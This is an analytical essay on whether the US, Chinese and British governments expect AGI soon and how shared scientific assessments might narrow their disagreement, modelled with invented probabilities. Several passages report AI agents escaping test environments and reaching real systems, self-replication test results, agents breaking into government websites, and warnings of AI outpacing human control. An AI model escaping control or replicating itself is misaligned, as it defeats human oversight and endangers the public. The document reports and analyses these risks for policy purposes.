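Johnson is more persuasive about institutions than about vocabulary. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, directed by Song-Chun Zhu, who came from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so "general" in its name can hardly mean "multi-purpose". Anhui province followed with a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai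 published a programme that listed several routes to it, including robots and brain-inspired systems. As ChinaTalk's Believer points out, Gao Wen, who heads a major state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. Of the published remarks, his comes closest to an expectation from someone with access to the leadership, but he gave no year.

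Johnson also objects to the inference that a government interested in adoption must be uninterested in AGI. He describes the two as complementary because adoption brings in revenue and political support, while frontier research reduces dependence on foreign technology. Another article in The Wire China made a similar objection in 2026, after the release of two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, surprised people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't interested in the frontier. The objection is sound, but the models only show what Chinese companies can build, and a company might build them simply to sell a better chatbot.

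CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) makes the boldest claim, calling AGI a national goal and describing a project in Wuhan to reach it. Most American companies train models on an enormous stock of existing text, but state-funded institutes in Wuhan want AI to learn by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute and Huawei are spreading AI services through the city's industry, and an institute led by Peking University is building a "large-scale social simulator" in which artificial agents stand in for millions of residents. The developers hope that the systems will improve through use and eventually become general.

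The simulator also has a use that doesn't depend on AGI. Zhu has said that it could help officials manage very large cities and monitor the movement of their populations, which a one-party state would want whatever it thought about machine intelligence. Two months after CSET claimed that AGI was a national goal, *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the China consultancy Sinolytics, reported that China had not officially designated it as one. Sinolytics seems to have been right about the official designation. The Five-Year Plan has since narrowed the difference between the two accounts, although exploring paths to AGI doesn't yet commit the state to achieving it.

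The Wuhan project is relevant to timelines in another way. If some Chinese officials expect AGI to come from systems that learn in the physical world, the results that alarm American forecasters may not alarm them, because they will see rapid progress on what they consider the wrong approach. A treaty limit on the size of training runs might also matter less to them, since the slogan of Zhu's method is "small data, big tasks".

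Johnson, and Hannas and colleagues, may well be right that parts of the Chinese state are pursuing AGI, but a government can pursue AGI while expecting it on almost any timeline. Governments have funded nuclear fusion research for about 70 years without expecting it to supply power within a year. The milestones Johnson mentions for 2027, 2030 and 2035 are AI Plus dates for adopting AI, not for reaching AGI. B's 10 percent could therefore be accurate even if the Chinese government funds every institute on Johnson's list.

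### Company leaders and the Party

Much of the quotable evidence that China expects AGI comes from businesspeople. In September 2025 Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), the head of Alibaba, said the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty. He expected AI to then develop into a superintelligence that improves itself. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

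Johnson offers Wu's statement as evidence that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable. But Wu runs a company that sells computing power, and seven months earlier it had promised to spend over 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on data centres and related equipment. He had to explain that spending to shareholders. Other executives disagree with him, including Robin Li of Baidu, who has said that the best systems are far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it.

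Chinese companies also tend to define AGI less ambitiously than their American rivals and to expect it later. Lab staff told Graylin that AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work" and was one long-term aim among several. Chan found that Chinese executives rarely give the very early dates common in America. The most striking warning he cites came from a senior DeepSeek researcher, who thought AI might take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years.

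The companies do have the leadership's attention. Liang has met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. Yan Junjie, who founded the AI company MiniMax and is also aiming for AGI, met Li in early 2026. Liang's meeting with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report. According to ChinaTalk, the finished report promised wide use of large models and AI-equipped phones and computers but did not mention AGI. So the leaders have heard from people who expect AGI but haven't publicly adopted their view. The state's growing financial interest may bring the leaders and the companies closer. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that central and local governments are asking start-ups for shares.

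### Human control, and the answer to calls for a slowdown

Xi gave his fullest public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he places AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which took decades to change the world. He also says AI is advancing "at a staggering speed", asks how people will get along with "thinking machines", and calls for measures to "forestall loss of control".

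In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists, Arcesati says this is Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She isn't sure he means what AI safety researchers mean, because "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to censorship, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The visitors to Shanghai also disagreed. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that safety meant security and control of information, and he doubted that proposals about runaway AI would get far. His colleague Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and repeated a safety researcher's joke that the researcher could have written them.

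Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same DigiChina collection that officials treated dangers from the models themselves as remote while Chinese models lagged, and began to take them seriously as the gap closed. If she is right, Beijing's concern depends more on its own companies' progress than on American warnings. In the example's terms, B's estimate of k, the shared loss from a race, would grow as B caught up.

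The Foreign Ministry's best-known statement of the year gives no timeline either. On 12 September Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development worldwide, predicting that without a slowdown a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. Two days later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the published remarks he neither accepted nor disputed the forecast. His wording was close to routine, since a ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had said in June that AI should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

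Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales so that America would stay ahead, and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". In the two-state example, a laggard that expects decisive AI soon should accept worse terms than a sceptical one, so a sharp refusal is slight evidence that the laggard expects a long timeline. The evidence is very slight here because Guo was answering a question about a businessman's essay, not a government's offer, and had good reason to sound unworried. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society gives the simpler explanation that Beijing wonders what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington also denies it the chips.

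Xi spoke about control again when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "always under human control", according to an account by Xinhua, the state news agency, in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards described a more specific commitment, an agreement that humans would always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his account beside a Xinhua sentence that doesn't mention weapons.

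Neither version implies a date. Armies already use AI to help choose targets, and Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that concerns surrounding the meeting included AI agents that had broken into government websites. Xi could have said everything he did even if he expected nothing beyond today's systems. His remarks are better evidence that Beijing thinks AI can do harm than that it thinks AGI is near.

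### What open sources can't show

Outsiders see only summaries of Politburo study sessions, as Arcesati notes, and those summaries leave out whatever the leaders don't want foreigners to read. Nobody outside knows what the intelligence services and the armed forces have told Xi about AGI, whether they agree, or how much the laboratories have told officials about unreleased models. It is unclear from the Five-Year Plan which translation its drafters had in mind, and they may not have agreed on one. ChinaTalk adds that asking "is China racing?" assumes a single Chinese view, when founders, investors and ministries want different things.

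Beijing's public indifference to AGI is weak evidence of what it expects, because a state that is behind has reasons to feign indifference, as the Soviet Union did during the Moon race. Chan replies that a government hiding a race to AGI would be unlikely to let executives talk about AGI every week or put the term in the names of state institutes. This is a good argument against a secret crash programme but a weaker one against a private belief that AGI is near, because Xi could expect AGI by 2030 and still let Wu talk about it freely.

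Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing privately expects AGI within a few years. Suppose also that a government that didn't expect it would sound indifferent 95 percent of the time, and that one that did would still sound indifferent 60 percent of the time, to hide its expectation or to avoid alarming people. Hearing indifference from Beijing should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 21 percent.

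Beijing's hesitation over imported chips is more informative, because hesitating would set back a government in a hurry. If 70 percent of unhurried governments would hesitate and only 20 percent of hurried ones, the probability that Beijing is in a hurry falls from 21 percent to about 7 percent. These figures are invented, and the drop depends heavily on the 20 percent estimate. An analyst who thinks a hurried Beijing would be just as likely to hesitate, in order to protect its own chipmakers, should stay at 21 percent.

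## What London expects

Britain's expectations are easier to follow than Washington's or Beijing's because it publishes measurements of AI progress and scenarios for its own planners. Outsiders have to use plans, chip sales and speeches to infer what the other two governments expect. Neither the British measurements nor the scenarios give a probability for any date, though, and British ministers have gone further in their warnings than in their legislation.

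### From Bletchley to the Security Institute

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Their companies sell AI, so they had a commercial reason to say this. In November 2023 Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute, which would let the government test models itself.

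At an international summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government (2023). The summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The signatories acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Chambers (2023) reported. That phrase includes no date, and two governments can agree that a catastrophe is possible even if one puts the probability at 80 percent and the other at 10, so the signatures are weak evidence of either side's timeline.

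The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, prepared scenarios for 2030 in the same year. It set two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and who would control it, which produced 32 combinations. Its analysts discarded the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 to write up. The resulting *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* admitted that nobody knew what the most advanced models would be able to do.

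In January 2025 the new Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth, and soon afterwards it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Neither step is much evidence of when the government expects AGI. A government would want growth from AI whether AGI was five years away or fifty, and the renamed institute still tests for the abilities a model would need to escape human control.

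### Five versions of 2030

The government's fullest account of what might happen is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with the AI Security Institute and published in June. It isn't a statement of policy, and it gives no likelihoods.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who leads | Relations between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | The US, narrowly | Competition continues, with more trade controls |
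| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Many countries compete, and Chinese systems dominate outside the US and Europe | American and Chinese spheres of influence |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Several US companies | Allies share safety standards, but compliance is hard to confirm |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth, from 2029 | Two US companies | Other countries depend on foreign AI |
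| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | A US public-private partnership, with China close behind | An arms race as tense as the Cold War |

Take-Off is the scenario closest to decisive AI, with even a small lead potentially leaving a rival "blind and defenceless" against cyberattack. London therefore treats a decisive advantage by 2030 as plausible enough to plan for, though this does not mean it expects one.

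The Government Office for Science writes that AGI could come well after 2030 if the design behind today's models has fundamental limits, or before 2030 if companies can improve and scale current techniques fast enough. It advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before anyone reaches it. This advice is sensible for a health department but less useful to a treaty negotiator, because what a rival demands in return for restraint may depend on whether it expects a decisive AI system.

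Expectations have risen since the first set of scenarios. The office replaced the old "AI Disappoints" scenario with Slow Burn, explaining that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest score on its new capability scale means systems substantially better than those of 2026. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability from the start and used only the last three in the table. Its planners may have wanted a hard test for their policies rather than a forecast, but two parts of one government were already working from different assumptions.

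### How the AI Security Institute measures progress

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models almost never finished software tasks that take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they finished over 40 percent of them. On simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, although the institute had no evidence of a model trying this unprompted. The institute called AGI "plausible" in the coming years and said the report should not be read as a forecast.

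Its best-known figure concerns hacking. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, the method has four steps:

1. The researchers assign each task the time that a human expert would need. They timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Models attempt the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.
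3. From the success rates, the researchers work out the length of task that each model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes.
4. They fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date and read off how long the task length takes to double.

The institute put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, in February 2026. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes a little over seven doublings, which is almost five years at the first rate and under three at the second. The institute warns that its curve isn't a prediction, so this arithmetic only illustrates how much one revision can matter.

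Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend, and the institute couldn't tell whether they had started a new one. Its tests had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and few people had been available to time those six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The token limit makes the results understate what the models can do, but success rates without it are so high that the researchers can't calculate a task length.

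The doubling time looks fairly robust. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the institute gets 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. The implications for the balance of power are far less certain. In a different test, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, but it started with access to the network, which had no active defenders. B's leaders could accept all these numbers and still doubt that AI could disarm a well-defended state. The institute says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

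### From measurement to policy

The measurements do reach ministers. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI. After Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the May figure in a statement to Parliament on 7 September. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) also described the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and reached real systems. Narayan warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI's abilities outpaced the means of controlling it.

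His remedies were £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, and a series of cybersecurity measures. He listed no bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), perhaps partly because he judged that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

Parliament was less patient. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. More than 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that this wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the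 world on frontier AI safety*).

Four days later, in a speech that the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Because Trump's renaming order had come two weeks earlier, "super intelligence" could have meant machines far beyond human ability or just today's AI.

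In November, the National Cyber Security Centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). This is the clearest date in the recent British record, but it is for an attack that existing kinds of AI system might carry out.

On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. They said AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching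 a dangerous tipping point.

He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of them caps training or pauses development. A government that expects advanced AI to be far off could sign such a compact while giving up little, just as it could join a testing exchange.

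The leaders' summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about sixfold in the year between the speech and the summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

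His government's spending suggests less urgency about AI that improves itself. The budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the bill that Downing Street promised to pass covers cybersecurity. Britain is already suffering cyberattacks, including one on its work and pensions ministry that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. A government that gave decisive AI only a 10 percent chance might therefore spend the money in much the same way.

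### What Britain stands to lose

The Government Office for Science judges that only American or Chinese laboratories have the money, talent, power and infrastructure to reach AGI in the next five years. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. In the Take-Off scenario, Washington gives Britain and its other close intelligence allies limited access to the leading systems months after its own agencies get them, and Britain loses much of its influence.

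A country in this position has less reason to race, but its expected timeline still affects whether it prefers a limit on AI. Suppose every country would lose 0.05 of the stakes in products under a limit, and an average of 0.3 in a race that ends in decisive AI. Leader A would also gain 0.2 in power from such a race, so it prefers the limit only if it puts the chance of decisive AI above 50 percent. A bystander that gains no power prefers the limit if it puts that chance above 17 percent. If it shares B's estimate of 10 percent, it would rather have the products. British ministers want the products, and the Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of the country's productivity growth.

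The same arithmetic gives Britain a motive to exaggerate. If restraint by others suits London at most probabilities, foreign governments should ask whether London would publish evidence that AI was slowing down. The institute's openness about its method partly addresses this concern, because other experts can check whether its conclusions follow.

Britain could also ease the disclosure problem that troubles A. The institute tested Mythos Preview before release, so it could tell another government what the model could do without revealing how to build it. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill. According to the radio station Gaydio, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing before release. Beijing might also distrust Britain because it is a close intelligence ally of the United States, and because Britain's cyber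 agency named China as probably the country best equipped to attack British infrastructure with AI.

### Whether the evidence has moved other governments

The strongest sign of influence would be a foreign government changing its policy or estimate and citing the institute's findings as the reason. The public record contains no clear case of Washington or Beijing doing this.

The institute has most visibly influenced its own government. Burnham quoted its letter, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* attributes his warning to the institute's research. Even here, other causes are hard to rule out, because Burnham had spoken to Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and the attack on the work and pensions ministry had happened only days before.

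Other countries have been willing to work with the institute. In his September statement to Parliament, Narayan mentioned its relationships with counterpart bodies overseas. But governments can share tests without agreeing on AI timelines, so this cooperation is stronger evidence that Britain can bring governments together than that it can persuade them about timelines.

The United States has influenced Britain at least as clearly as Britain has influenced the United States. At the global AI summit of 2025, Britain alone joined the United States in refusing to sign the joint principles. In September 2026, four months after the institute published its doubling time, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration gives the institute's American counterpart about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according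 to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

British figures may add little to what Washington can learn from its own companies. Beijing could learn more from them, but if Xiaomeng Lu is right that Chinese officials began to worry as their own models caught up, domestic results will matter more than British ones there too. The November letter is too recent to judge. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which will give both governments something specific to accept or reject.

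## Whether shared scientific assessments narrow the gap

An assessment that many governments set up together should be harder for foreign officials to dismiss than British figures, which they can set aside as one country's work. If A and B appoint a joint panel and both accept its report, how much the report changes their beliefs about timelines depends on how much more likely its findings would be if decisive AI were coming within the agreement's term than if it weren't.

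### What one shared report can do

If the findings are three times as likely when decisive AI is coming as when it is not, a rational government triples its odds. A's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, which raises its estimate from 80 to 92 percent. B's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises its estimate from 10 to 25 percent. The gap falls from 70 percentage points to 67.

Shared evidence multiplies both sides' odds by the same number, so A's odds stay 36 times B's whatever the report contains. The gap between their probabilities narrows only because neither can pass 100 percent. To bring the two within 10 points of each other, the findings would have to be about 80 times as likely if decisive AI is coming as if it is not. Weaker evidence can widen the gap. Findings that are one and a half times as likely raise A to 86 percent and B to 14, which increases the gap from 70 points to 71.

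The last column of the table gives a threshold for k, the average loss to each side if a race ends in decisive AI. With no other racing costs and no inspection, some deal exists when k exceeds that threshold.

| What the shared report contains | A | B | Gap (points) | Shared loss needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 80% | 10% | 70 | 0.16 |
| Findings 3 times as likely if decisive AI is coming | 92% | 25% | 67 | 0.11 |
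| Findings 10 times as likely if it is coming | 98% | 53% | 45 | 0.06 |
| Findings 3 times as likely if it isn't coming | 57% | 4% | 54 | 0.18 |
| Findings 10 times as likely if it isn't coming | 29% | 1% | 27 | 0.19 |

Reassuring evidence closes the gap faster than alarming evidence, because A's estimate of 80 percent is closer than B's to the middle of the scale, where estimates move most. But it makes this kind of deal slightly harder, since both governments have less to fear from a race. Alarming evidence barely closes the gap at first, but it still helps because B starts to take the shared loss seriously. The gap in timelines is therefore a poor measure of whether an assessment has helped.

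Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the best-known assessment, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* that he grows more optimistic about states working together as evidence of AI's risks builds up. The table supports him within its limits, because evidence that AI is dangerous raises k for both sides, and evidence that it is coming soon makes B care about k.

These figures apply if both governments give the report the same weight. If B's leaders ignore it because they think A's companies had too much influence on it, A moves to 92 percent, B stays at 10, and the gap grows to 82 points.

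They also assume that the findings are new. A panel that summarises published research tells a government little if it has already read that research, and the government shouldn't count the same evidence twice. Nor does the panel reveal A's secrets. If A's leaders are confident because of unreleased models, or because they started from a different prior, their odds will still be 36 times B's after any number of public reports.

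### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and the AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated someone to its advisory panel, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. China and Britain are on the list, but the United States is not. It backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, still reviewed drafts, so the government's absence probably reflects its politics more than disagreement with the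 science.

Nominating an expert commits a government to very little, and China could do so while rejecting the entire assessment. The nominees give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to include, and a disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

On timelines, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed:

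| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law in computer chips |
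| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four plausible, and Bengio and colleagues find "little expert consensus" on which is the most likely. A's leaders can accurately cite the last row, and B's leaders can accurately cite the first two. A panel could have written this table whether or not decisive AI was coming, so reading it shouldn't change either government's beliefs much.

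The breadth partly reflects who took part. The writers and senior advisers include Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu, who expect gradual change, as well as researchers who study the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. A text acceptable to all of them has to include the range of their views. This represents their disagreement honestly and gives A's and B's officials a common set of scenarios to argue about, but it can't settle which scenario they should plan for.

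In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it would in six at the 2018 to 2024 pace. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters. Those figures are much closer together than A's and B's, though the forecasters were answering a different question from whether AI will be decisive.

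The best evidence that the assessment has influenced thinking in Beijing concerns AI's risks rather than its timelines. *Seminar discusses global challenges and the need for shared governance* (Xu, 2026), a story in the state-run China Daily, lists China among the countries whose experts contributed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends the assessment's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic harm) as a framework for official talks. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, so this is a scholar's suggestion and not government policy.

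### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States insisted on a recorded vote, which was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's delegate asked it to make help for developing countries a core issue, and Britain's urged the members to publish their rules for handling disagreements.

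China, the United States and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Members serve as individuals, so an American professor can sign a finding that the American government rejects.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report therefore divides the future into short, medium and long term without attaching years. It puts self-improving AI and "exponential acceleration" in the long term, which could mean 2029 or 2060.

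Both governments in the example could also find support elsewhere in the text. The panel compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, as B's leaders would, but notes that people have adopted AI far faster. It also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, and adds that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks. "Soon" is vague enough to fit both ends of that range, though an eightfold increase in task length would take 12 months at the fast end and 21 at the slow end.

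A government could easily count the same evidence twice when it reads the two assessments. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Both documents also draw on much of the same research. Suppose B's leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that decisive AI is coming, and that each assessment's findings are three times as likely if it is coming as if it isn't. If they treated the assessments as separate evidence, they would raise their estimate to 50 percent. If the second only repeats the first, they should raise it to just 25 percent.

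Doubts about the panel's independence make it harder for its assessments to narrow the gap. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ukraine had earlier objected to the Russian member over his links to a state-owned bank. Neither complaint shows that the panel's findings are wrong, but either would give a reluctant government a respectable reason to ignore them.

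The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The United States objected to the panel's existence, so better forecasts wouldn't resolve that objection.

### A smaller, bilateral route

In a more modest effort, scholars at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has released three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

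Officials in the two capitals use "general AI" and "super intelligence" so loosely that they could disagree about a date without noticing that they meant different machines. Agreeing on definitions requires no one to reveal secrets. It can also show that part of the gap between their timelines was only a difference in terms, which no amount of evidence about AI progress would show.

A glossary doesn't contain probabilities, though. In the same collection, Lu Chuanying writes that the timing of AGI is unpredictable and the technical route to it unclear. He contrasts researchers who want to understand the nature of intelligence first with companies that expect to reach AGI by making today's models bigger. Two people who disagree about this could share every definition and still interpret the same test result differently.

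The talks have also become harder to hold. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some may worry taking part would jeopardize their future travel or harm their institutions. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

### Test bans, ozone and climate

In the summer of 1958, governments asked experts from four Western and four Communist countries to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. The experts met in Geneva and agreed within two months that a network of up to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships would have a good chance of detecting tests as small as one to five kilotons.

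For underground explosions, the experts had relied heavily on one American test from 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, and the seismic signals were weaker than the first had suggested. A hidden test would therefore look like a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are far more common. When American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side resisted reopening a question it considered closed. American scientists then argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. A second meeting of experts in late 1959 ended in disagreement, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

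The trouble in 1958 was that the new evidence came from one side's weapons programme, that side included powerful opponents of a ban, and nobody had agreed beforehand what to do if the numbers changed. The science itself was not especially bad. A joint report on AI would be vulnerable to the same problems. It would rely on published models while A's companies were already testing the next ones, and B would have good reason to suspect any startling result that A produced halfway through the talks.

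The Montreal Protocol is the most common example of science leading to a treaty. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

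The political scientist Peter Haas gave much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy goals. He argued that these experts mattered because they held posts in American agencies and the UN's environment programme, where they could press for strict controls on CFCs. Commercial interest is a rival explanation, since the big chemical companies could hope to sell substitutes.

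When the negotiators signed, scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone loss. The treaty required regular reviews against new scientific assessments, and in 1990, when the evidence was much stronger, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs. Geneva had no such procedure. But ozone was an easier problem, because no state could gain power over another by destroying the ozone layer first. In the example's terms, w equalled s, so a disagreement about dates couldn't have closed the bargaining range.

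Climate science has a longer record of shared assessments. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and their representatives approve the summary of each report line by line, so no member can easily disown it afterwards. One key estimate in the reports is how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. An American scientific panel put it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius in 1979. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 degrees only in 2021.

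During those four decades governments signed the climate treaties of 1992, 1997 and 2015, so they evidently didn't need a narrower estimate to agree. But shared science didn't keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. It joined, left, rejoined and announced a second departure in 2025, and each reversal followed a change of president. Even if line-by-line approval makes a finding official, later governments may not act on it.

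### What would move a government

The two AI assessments mostly describe public evidence, but the most valuable evidence isn't public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. This selection weakens the evidence even when every published result is true. Suppose a test has a 30 percent chance of producing a striking result if decisive AI is near and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. A striking result from a single test chosen in advance is then three times as likely if decisive AI is near. If a company runs five tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that it is striking is 83 percent if decisive AI is near and 41 percent if it isn't, so a striking result is only about twice as likely. B should then move its estimate to 18 percent instead of 25, and the gap between A and B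 doesn't shrink.

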